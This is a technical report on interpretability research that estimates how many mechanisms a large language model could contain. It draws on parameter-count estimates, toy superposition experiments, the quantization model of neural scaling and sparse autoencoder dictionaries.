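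Differences in training data and training length could make the estimates too high or too low. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about twice as much per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times instead of 100. A closed model that trained for longer, or on more text about the people and places in the questions, would therefore look larger than an open model of the same size. Such errors may already affect the estimates for open models, since the method overestimates the size of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the two example models, by a factor of about four.

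Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, adds another uncertainty. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post suggested that the estimation method might overestimate the size of distilled models. Another correctly replied that distillation can't give a small model more capacity for facts, but a distilled model could still use its capacity better than the models used to fit the line, which would make the estimate too high. If the developer distilled the model mostly on reasoning problems, it might instead learn few obscure facts, which would make the estimate too low.

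A model's release date seems to matter less. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models contained no more knowledge than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result in every variation they tried on the earlier data. These results support using one line for models from different years, at least while developers keep training on similar kinds of text.

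### A plausible range

Performance on other tasks is a poor guide to size. Mistral reported a blind comparison of code in which graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to Kimi K3 in 64 per cent of cases, although Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters. The same graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases, but that doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is the larger model.

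For the largest closed models, a reasonable range for N is about 1 to 10 trillion total parameters, though this is a judgement rather than the result of a single calculation. The lower end is based on the estimates for GPT-5.5, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which are all above 1 trillion in the revised version, and on the open models of at least that size that several developers have released. It isn't a firm minimum, because many of the intervals extend well below it. The same companies' smaller models could also have far fewer parameters.

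The upper end is less certain. Kimi K3 shows that a developer can build and release a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but the largest model used to fit Li's line has 1.6 trillion, and only a few have more than 1 trillion. Any estimate of 5 or 10 trillion therefore assumes that the line stays straight well beyond that range.

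## How much of their capacity trained networks use

Training may leave part of a model's capacity unused or fill it with memorised text. The ceiling N × b × u / c accounts for this with the utilisation u, the share of the stored bits that specify mechanisms. The clearest evidence on u comes from networks with a few dozen neurons, where researchers know exactly which functions the network has to compute.

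### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It had 50 ReLU neurons, and its task was to apply ReLU separately to each of its 100 inputs. In each example, most inputs were zero and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

A network that doesn't share neurons between inputs can use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² between −1 and 1 is 1/6, so each ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. The average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. When the inputs were sparse, the network of Braun and colleagues had a lower error than this, which looked like computation in superposition.

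Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The network placed its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then carried the inputs straight to the output. The target output was x + ReLU(x), and the connection was supposed to supply x, leaving the neurons to compute only ReLU(x).

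However, random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivered each input mixed with a little of the other 99. The neurons had to correct this as well. Their actual target was therefore

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix containing the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues built an equivalent network in which they could set M directly. With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the network did no better than one that uses only half its inputs. When M was random, the error fell as its entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. Its error immediately returned to the baseline, so the shared solution still depended on mixing after training had found it.

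They didn't recover the whole mechanism. A hand-built solution based on M alone beat the baseline but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single runs. Still, the result for M = 0 is enough to reject the original network as an example of computation in superposition.

### How the loss changes the result

Removing the mixing isn't enough to make a trained network share neurons between functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network on ReLU(x) alone, with two active inputs on average. Under the usual squared error, it again learned only half the functions. When they trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

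The exponent in the loss matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Suppose a network can either ignore a function and get one output wrong by 1, or share neurons to compute it and get fifty outputs wrong by 0.2 each. Ignoring the function gives a total squared error of 1 and sharing gives 2, so squared error favours ignoring it. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.08, which favours sharing.

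Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3 to 5 per cent of its mean, compared with 99.9 per cent under squared error. The network trained on fourth-power error had about 1/28 of the fourth-power loss of a network that ignores half the functions.

In the shared solution, each feature has a code of five to seven neurons. Its weights are about 0.34 to those neurons and about −0.02 to all the others. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The output weights recover the features by approximately inverting the input weights. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values produced by one feature and moved them to the neurons of another feature whose code was the same length. For every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest.

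With the shared code, the outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking them also reduces the interference in the outputs of inactive features. The experiment fixed the load at two functions per neuron, so it doesn't measure the most that sharing could achieve.

Even for a network this well understood, u depends on what counts as specifying a mechanism. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network from a designed code with five neurons per feature and only three adjustable numbers, and its loss was only 12 per cent higher than the trained network's. Choosing five neurons out of 50 takes 21 bits, so the codes for 100 features take about 2,100 bits. The network's 10,000 parameters could hold 20,000 to 40,000 bits at the measured 2 to 4 bits each, which puts u between 5 and 11 per cent. But the choice of neurons hardly matters as long as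 the codes overlap little, and a short program could generate suitable codes, so u is close to zero if we count only the information the task requires.

*Compressed Computation*, which trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, also changed the objective. Most pairs have both inputs off, so Newgas weighted the rarer cases more heavily until all three (neither, one or both inputs on) contributed equally to the loss. Language models are instead trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, which penalises confident mistakes severely but is not a fourth power. Neither toy result therefore shows how much sharing occurs in language models.

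### Sharing without a shortage

Networks trained on logical formulas also develop shared codes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output to report whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight chosen pairs. After training, both inputs of a pair had positive weights to the same group of neurons. One pair used six neurons, another used four, and one neuron served four pairs. A negative bias kept these neurons mostly inactive unless both inputs of a pair were on. This structure is close to the output channels that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

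Adler and colleagues could read the formula from the weights. They matched each input with the other input whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most strongly with its own. With enough training data, this almost always recovered every pair.

The network had sixteen neurons, though eight would have been enough to give each pair its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training found a shared code because far more arrangements of weights produce overlapping codes than separate ones. Newgas saw something similar on the all-pairs task, where 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. Even a network with 4,950 neurons, one for each pair, used every neuron for every output. Shared neurons are therefore poor evidence that a network is close to its capacity.

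Adler and colleagues also increased the load until training failed. They used 32 inputs, groups of four instead of pairs, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to build up when the number of groups reached the number of neurons, so these networks barely achieved superposition.

The limit comes from the space available for codes. About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of each neuron's input weights were positive. In a network with 32 neurons, the neurons with positive output weights therefore have roughly 16 × 16 = 256 positive input weights. Each neuron in a group's code uses four of these weights, so there is room for 64 code neurons, or two per group when there are 32 groups. Errors appeared when the average number of code neurons per group fell below about two, and training produced no other way to do the task.

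This breaking point corresponds to about 370 bits, the information in an unordered list of 32 groups when there are 35,960 ways to choose each group of four inputs from 32. The network has 1,089 parameters, which gives 0.34 bits per parameter. The same calculation gives 0.36 for 16 neurons and 0.31 for 64. These values are 8 to 18 per cent of the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that networks can hold when they memorise random data.

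That comparison is rough. Training lasted at most 100 passes over 20,000 examples, and the networks may have stored more after errors began. Networks trained on pairs could also handle many more groups, because different pairs can share more weights. But the consistent figures across three sizes suggest that ordinary training can leave much of a network's storage capacity unused when the task is computation.

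### Readable functions and used functions

Researchers can look for computations in a large model by training a probe to read them from its activations. This can greatly overstate what the model uses, because a probe can read the AND of every pair of inputs even from the wide random layers that Hänni and colleagues studied.

To read one AND, we divide the neurons into those whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. We assume that the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that no other inputs are on.

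| Inputs on | Average output, same signs | Average output, opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The difference between the two averages is positive only when both inputs are on, so rescaling it gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons makes the error fall roughly as 1/√D, where D is the number of neurons in the layer. Every AND could therefore be readable from a layer whose output goes to no other part of the network.

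Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) was able to read arbitrary XORs ("one or the other but not both") from language models. They also advise caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders a model uses.

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the feature from the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Shi and colleagues place the claim that a model uses a feature near the top of a six-level scale of claims about features. The lowest-level claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature, and the highest is that an account of the mechanism correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

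Interventions are hard to turn into a count. A feature that matters only in rare situations appears unused if the test inputs leave those situations out. If the model has two copies of a mechanism, removing just one may change nothing. None of the seven capacity quantities that Shi and colleagues list counts only features with a causal effect, and the field has no accepted measure that does.

### Effective feature counts

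Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count based on how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and F/N is the degree of superposition, where N here stands for the number of neurons in the layer, not the number of parameters. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70 per cent of the activity and the others have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6.

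In 100 toy networks that each squeezed 20 features into five neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least some of the time. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. On that basis, 5,600 would be about 11 times.

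Either figure suggests substantial superposition, but the absolute number depends on the autoencoder. On a simple artificial task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the training penalty for active latents was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split features into ever smaller pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F mainly to compare networks measured in the same way.

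F also measures how active latents are, not how much the network uses them. A rarely active latent adds little to F even if it controls an important behaviour, while a strongly active one adds a lot even if no later computation uses it. And because F counts features instead of the bits that specify mechanisms, F/N does not convert directly into u.

Compressing a network doesn't always produce superposition. Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and found about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively, although the hand-compiled version of the reversal network had 45 dimensions. When they compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than effective features, performance fell and F/N did not rise above 1. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse enough to share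 dimensions.

### Redundancy and compression

A network can also use its capacity to store spare copies of features. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, encourages this because losing one neuron could otherwise erase a feature. Bereska and colleagues found that stronger dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, with the largest effect in narrow networks. They propose that each feature spread over more neurons, which left less room for others. Such copies take up capacity in the ceiling formula without adding distinct mechanisms.

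Compression can reveal idle or duplicated capacity in large models. If a shorter description of the weights produces the same behaviour, the behaviour needs no more information than that description contains. For example, if Llama 3 70B behaved identically with 4 bits per parameter, 280 billion bits would be enough to specify everything it does. That is at least as high as the top of the capacity range estimated earlier, so rounding to 4 bits would not by itself reveal any idle or duplicated capacity.

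Pruning, which sets some parameters to zero, saves less storage than it appears to because the positions of the remaining parameters must also be recorded. If a developer could remove half the parameters and store the rest in 4 bits each, the remaining values would take 2 bits per original parameter. Recording their positions could take another bit, for a total of 3. Low-rank compression replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. For an 8,192 by 28,672 matrix, this saves parameters only if the rank is below about 6,370.

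Simple rounding to 4 bits removed about two thirds of the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, so a language model that loses nothing under the same rounding is probably less full than those networks were. However, a test for losses would have to cover rare facts and rarely used circuits, because a model could lose these with little change in its average performance on ordinary text. Even a perfect compression test measures the information in all of a model's behaviour, including memorised facts, so it can't show how much of that information belongs to mechanisms.

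### Whether a stored fact is a mechanism

Weights that turn "Paris" and "capital of" into "France" are a mechanism under this report's definition. A complete explanation of a model's answers would also need a separate entry for this fact, because no general rule would produce it.

The argument against counting stored facts is that a fact may be only data that a mechanism uses. In Basareh and colleagues' largest network, the shared procedure took up only 4,617 of about 321,000 parameters. If only that procedure counts and every parameter holds the same number of bits, u is about 1.4 per cent. If the facts count too, u is close to 100 per cent. Large models may also store facts in their MLPs, where the boundary between data and procedure is less clear.

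The estimate can either count facts as mechanisms or leave them out, as long as u and c follow the same convention. Suppose a network holds a million bits, of which 900,000 record facts at 50 bits each and 100,000 specify general mechanisms at 1,000 bits each. Counting facts gives 18,100 mechanisms, and leaving them out gives 100. Combining u = 1 from the first convention with c = 1,000 from the second gives 1,000, which is wrong under both.

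How a language model divides its bits between facts and reusable computation is much less certain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that larger models recall more obscure facts, so at least some of their extra capacity stores facts. But training can also replace stored answers with a rule. Bereska and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 53 and saw the number of effective features drop sharply when it began to answer unseen questions correctly. They interpret this as a change from storing individual answers to using a more compact general method. Natural text contains both regularities and arbitrary facts, so neither result gives the proportions for a language model.

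### A range for utilisation

The value of u varies widely across the small networks, depending on the task and on what counts as a mechanism. The percentages below are calculated from the published dimensions and results, with capacity taken as 2 to 4 bits per parameter where needed.

| Network | What counts | u |
|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons, 100 ReLU functions (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) | The chosen code | 5 to 11% |
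| The same | Only what the task requires | Near 0 |
| Logical formulas (Adler and colleagues) | The list of groups when errors begin | 8 to 18% |
| Random facts (Basareh and colleagues) | The shared procedure | About 1% |
| The same | The procedure and the facts | Near 100% |

For a large language model, a reasonable working range is 0.01 to 1. The lower end is a judgement based on tiny networks. The true value could be lower if general machinery takes up a smaller share of a large model than of a one-layer transformer. It could also be far higher than 0.01, because reusable computation helps much more with predicting ordinary text than with memorising a list of random facts.

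None of these experiments measures u in a large language model, so an upper limit on the number of mechanisms should use u = 1. Setting u to 0.1 would lower the limit tenfold, but it would assume that 90 per cent of the model's stored information specifies no mechanisms.

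## From capacity to a number of mechanisms

To turn a model's capacity into a number of mechanisms, we need the description length c, the number of bits that specify one mechanism in the weights. Nobody has measured c in a language model. We can calculate it for a given definition of a mechanism, but plausible definitions give values that differ by a factor of about 2,700.

### What one mechanism costs

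The candidate that needs the fewest bits is a remembered item, such as a person's employer. The weights have to specify one of the possible answers, and 12 bits are enough to pick one out of 4,096. The memorisation experiments gave similar figures, with 8 bits for an invented person's employer, 16 for a birth date, and 14 for one of Basareh and colleagues' random facts.

A mechanism that combines two features costs more, because the weights have to determine which two. There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs among F features, so picking one takes about

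2 log₂ F − 1 bits.

This is 39 bits for a million features and 52 bits for a hundred million. It applies to the task that Adler and Shavit study, in which every AND produces a new feature with its own assigned place. If the mechanism instead writes to an existing feature, specifying which one adds 20 to 27 bits.

Parameter decomposition suggests a much larger unit. The simplest component of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, which reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, each direction has 8,192 numbers. If those numbers can take any values, the component has 16,384 parameters, or about 33,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter.

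The same component could also be specified with only about 53 bits if the model already has a dictionary of a hundred million feature directions, since those bits are enough to pick out the direction to read and the one to write. The full 33,000 bits are necessary only if both directions are arbitrary and nothing else in the model uses them.

Coarser units use even more capacity. Each layer of Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, which work separately. The layer's 151 million attention parameters come to about 2.4 million per head, or 4.7 million bits. If each head counted as one mechanism, the whole model would have only 5,120 of them.

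### Skills with a fixed cost in parameters

Mechanisms can also have a cost in parameters instead of bits. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjectured that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, each of which might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. (Despite the name, the model has nothing to do with rounding parameters to fewer bits.) A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If each quantum takes C parameters, a network with N parameters can learn about

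n ≈ N/C

of them. This is the same ceiling as before, with C = c/(b × u).

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain scaling laws. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model gets larger, although particular abilities can appear suddenly. In their model, the fraction of examples that use the k-th most common quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Suppose each example uses only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those examples by a fixed amount. After the network has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

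(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α/α.

Since n is N/C, this excess loss is proportional to N^−α. The smooth curve is then an average over a great many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 task bits and 500 control bits, with exactly one control bit on. That bit determined which three task bits mattered, and the network had to report whether an odd number of those three were on. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The networks had between 10 and 500 neurons. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had a size below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded, but the average loss fell smoothly as network size increased.

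A trained network may well use far more capacity on a mechanism than the mechanism's shortest description would take. In this task, specifying three bits out of 100 takes 17 bits. The largest network had about 300,000 parameters, or 600 for each subtask, which is 1,200 bits at 2 bits per parameter, though some of these parameters do work that all the subtasks need.

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, except in the largest model. But on most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, not just one. If quanta exist, most predictions must therefore depend on several of them.

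To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that such predictions probably rely on the same weights. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model continued a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24. The exponent expected from the scaling curve was −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This method doesn't count quanta, because the researchers chose the number of groups.

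The scaling curve doesn't reveal C either, because C affects only the constant in front of N^−α. With α = 0.083, the excess loss would rise by only 21 per cent if each quantum took up ten times as much capacity. An error of that size in the assumed benefit of each quantum would have the same effect, so an estimate of C from the loss could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The quantization model does give a limit that doesn't depend on C. A network can learn a quantum only if enough training examples use it. If learning a quantum takes 100 examples and the training text has 10 trillion tokens, there are enough examples for about 1.4 billion quanta with α = 0.083, or about 210 million with α = 0.24, the value suggested by the group sizes. Both numbers would be higher if predictions used several quanta at once. Still, training data could limit the number of mechanisms more tightly than capacity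 does.

### How well the quantization model has held up

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. On algorithmic tasks, models gradually learned internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task, so a jump in performance doesn't show that the mechanism appeared all at once.

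According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with the number of training steps.

Even an accurate prediction is weak evidence for quanta, since other theories also produce power laws. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu attributes part of the loss to interference between features in superposition, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and another part to errors that layers reduce by averaging. Neither effect requires separate skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines two kinds of explanation. If the data consists of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, a network learns discrete subtasks, as in the quantization model. If the data instead lies mostly on one smooth, low-dimensional surface, the network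 improves by approximating a function on that surface ever more closely, and there is no natural number of skills to count.

The assumption of a fixed C is also doubtful. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues, within the quantization framework, that an architecture that can express more kinds of computation can learn more tasks with the same number of parameters and training tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version of the framework in which parameters and unique training data jointly limit the number of quanta. If unique data is scarce, a larger model learns fewer quanta per parameter, so dividing N by a fixed C would overestimate its number of quanta.

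### Three estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, was surprised by how large these autoencoders were. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size, but one reader guessed that it was close in size to Llama 70B, which has a width of 8,192. The discussion below the post contains three different estimates of how many features a model of this size might have.

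| Calculation | Result | Parameters per item | Bits per item, at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion bits / 12 bits | 500 million | 140 | 280 |
| Width squared | 67 million | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Parameters / width | 8.5 million | 8,200 | 16,400 |

The estimate of 500 million features comes from guessing that the model has memorised about 6 billion bits and assuming that each feature represents 12 bits. The commenter called 12 "probably a bit optimistic". At 50 bits per feature, the estimate would be 120 million.

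Six billion bits in 70 billion parameters is 0.09 bits per parameter, 23 to 47 times less than the measured 2 to 4 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the same calculation would give 11.7 billion features instead of 500 million. The guess and the measurements can both be right if memorised items fill about 4 per cent of the capacity or less. Someone replied in the thread that 6 billion bits was reasonable but perhaps a little high, because models can exploit regularities in the world and so need to memorise less.

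Squaring the width gives 67 million. The commenter squared it because theoretical work and memorisation experiments suggest that the number of things a model can "know" grows with the square of its width. But this kind of result only describes how the number grows. Doubling the width would quadruple it, whether it started at a million or a billion. The calculation also ignores the number of layers. If each of the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B contributed 67 million items, the total would be 5.4 billion, or one for every 13 parameters.

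Recovering a model's features might take a dictionary with about as many parameters as the model has. In that case, dividing the model's parameter count by its width gives the number of latents in the dictionary, because each latent has a direction with one number per dimension. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, the result is 8.5 million latents. A sparse autoencoder also has a second vector for each latent, which it uses to compute how active the latent is, and counting both vectors halves the estimate to 4.3 million. The same 70 billion parameters could also specify 4.3 million unconstrained rank-one components, because each component needs two vectors of that length.

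The three results differ by a factor of 59 but don't really contradict one another, because each counts something different: memorised items, things a layer of a given width could handle, and latents in a dictionary. The commenter who proposed 500 million doubted that sparse autoencoders would work with features that rare, and that scaling them up would find every feature.

### A model with a trillion parameters

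A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, holds 2.1 trillion bits at 2 bits per parameter. If all of those bits specify mechanisms (u = 1), the ceiling N × b × u / c gives the following numbers.

| What counts as a mechanism | Cost c in bits | Most that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered item | 12 | 175 billion |
| A chosen pair of features | 50 | 42 billion |
| An unconstrained rank-one component | 33,000 | 64 million |

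The figure for rank-one components doesn't depend on b, because each component takes 16,384 parameters however many bits a parameter holds. The figure varies with the shape of the matrices, though. Each expert matrix in Kimi K2 is 7,168 by 2,048, so a rank-one component of it has only 9,216 parameters. If every matrix in the trillion-parameter model had this shape, the ceiling would rise to 114 million.

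The figure of 42 billion leaves out the bits needed to store the features. A pair takes about 50 bits only if the model already has directions for both features. In a residual stream of width 8,192, a hundred million arbitrary directions would take about 1.6 trillion bits at 2 bits per number, which is more than three quarters of the model's capacity. The remaining bits could specify only about 9 billion pairs. With a million features, the directions would take less than 1 per cent of the capacity and hardly affect the count. The directions would also take almost no bits if they followed a pattern, but nobody knows how closely the directions in a trained model follow one.

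### Which input matters most

Because the inputs multiply, their uncertainties are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The next table uses the ranges for a large closed model. The range for b extends down to 1.5 because mixture-of-experts models seem to store slightly less per parameter.

| Input | Low | High | High / low | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 | 1.0 |
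| Bits per parameter b | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Utilisation u | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Description cost c | 12 | 33,000 | 2,700 | 3.4 |
| Number of mechanisms | 460,000 | 3.3 trillion | 7 million | 6.9 |

The description cost, c, contributes as much uncertainty as the other three inputs combined. If a company published the exact size of its model, the highest estimate would still be about 730,000 times the lowest. Agreeing on a single value of c instead would reduce the ratio to about 2,700. At c = 50, for example, the estimates would run from 300 million to 800 billion mechanisms.

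The extremes require every input to be at one end of its range, so they exaggerate the likely spread. If the inputs are independent and each is uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale, the median estimate is about 1.2 billion mechanisms, and 90 per cent of the estimates fall between 14 million and 110 billion. About 70 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the estimate comes from c, 24 per cent from u, 6 per cent from N and 1 per cent from b.

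But u and c aren't independent, because counting remembered facts as mechanisms lowers c and raises u. If they were perfectly linked in this way, the 90 per cent range would widen to between 4 million and 380 billion. These percentages come from the assumed ranges, not from evidence about any actual model. Much of the uncertainty about c would also remain after measurement, because someone still has to decide what to count.

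### Shared structure

One objection to these ceilings is that mechanisms share structure, so each needs fewer bits than it would on its own. Suppose n mechanisms share S bits of common machinery and each needs s bits of its own. The average cost is then

c = s + S/n.

The shared procedure in Basareh and colleagues' largest network takes about 10,000 bits. Spread over 49,920 facts, it adds only 0.2 bits per fact to the 14 bits that each fact needs. When many mechanisms share the same machinery, c depends almost entirely on the private part s.

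For arbitrary mechanisms, s can't be zero, but it can be much smaller than 50 bits. If only the set of chosen pairs matters, and not where each result goes, a set of a million pairs from a million features takes about 20 bits per chosen pair. A set containing half of the possible pairs takes only 2 bits per chosen pair, since it can be described with one yes-or-no answer for each possible pair.

At that rate, 2.1 trillion bits could describe any selection from all the pairs of about 2 million features. A typical selection would contain around a trillion pairs, or one for each parameter. Adler and Shavit's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because when the order of the outputs doesn't matter and the network may make some errors, they prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to the number of ANDs. This doesn't show that training could find such a compact arrangement, or that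 the resulting network would work despite interference.

Sharing can therefore raise the ceiling far above 42 billion. But the formula is still useful for mechanisms that someone would have to list separately, because each of those has some private information by definition.

### Composition

Another objection is that mechanisms combine. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for usually treating skills as independent contributions that add up. It cites a theoretical framework by Arora and Goyal in which lower loss implies improvement on both individual skills and combinations of them. The number of combinations grows very quickly. A model that can use any four of its 1,000 skills together has about 41 billion combinations, close to the ceiling for chosen pairs in a trillion-parameter model.

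These combinations don't need 41 billion mechanisms. If a model can translate French and summarise recipes, it may be able to summarise a French recipe using the same weights. The combination counts as a separate mechanism only if some weights are specific to it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Models would learn in that order if they built complex abilities from parts they already had, but the components might also come first because they are easier.

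Composition therefore doesn't let a model contain more mechanisms than its capacity allows, but it makes the number of abilities a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. It also means that a complete list of mechanisms might not be enough to explain a network. Michaud and colleagues suggested that, if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, but they acknowledged that quanta may depend on one another. In that case, a researcher would also have to work out how they interact, and even 1,000 mechanisms have 499,500 pairs that could interact.

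## How large a dictionary full coverage would need

A model's capacity limits what it could contain. To find evidence of what it does contain, researchers use sparse autoencoders to extract a dictionary of features from the trained model, and can then check which known concepts the dictionary lacks. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI built dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, and both concluded that a complete one might have to be far larger.

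### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer and processes them in two steps. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each latent, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The result is the latent's strength f, which is zero for most latents on any one token. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

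squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ is a constant that the researcher chooses.

Suppose the activations contain one feature with strength a, and a latent has exactly the right direction for it. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The penalty makes the dictionary sparse by switching off weak latents, but it also makes every strong latent too weak by λ/2. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call this effect shrinkage and believe it significantly harms the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

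The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary before training. The size determines how many directions are available in total, not how many are active on one token. A small dictionary can only have latents for common features, while a larger one also has room for rarer and more specific ones.

Reconstruction error can't show which dictionary size is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it would have a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

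### The largest dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Gao and colleagues trained one on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Many of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Total latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
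| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 result makes it unlikely that 65 per cent of latents died because Sonnet's middle layer had run out of features. Dead latents mostly reflect the training method. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die when they took no precautions. They prevented most of this by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

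There is good evidence that many live latents correspond to something the model uses. One latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Most of the latents they checked also don't closely match any single neuron, since 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with a neuron in any earlier layer.

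The dictionaries still leave out a lot. The Sonnet dictionaries missed up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with only 10 per cent as much computation. They prefer this measure to a common one that compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The dictionary preserved 98.2 per cent of performance by the common measure, but setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that even a poor dictionary scores well.

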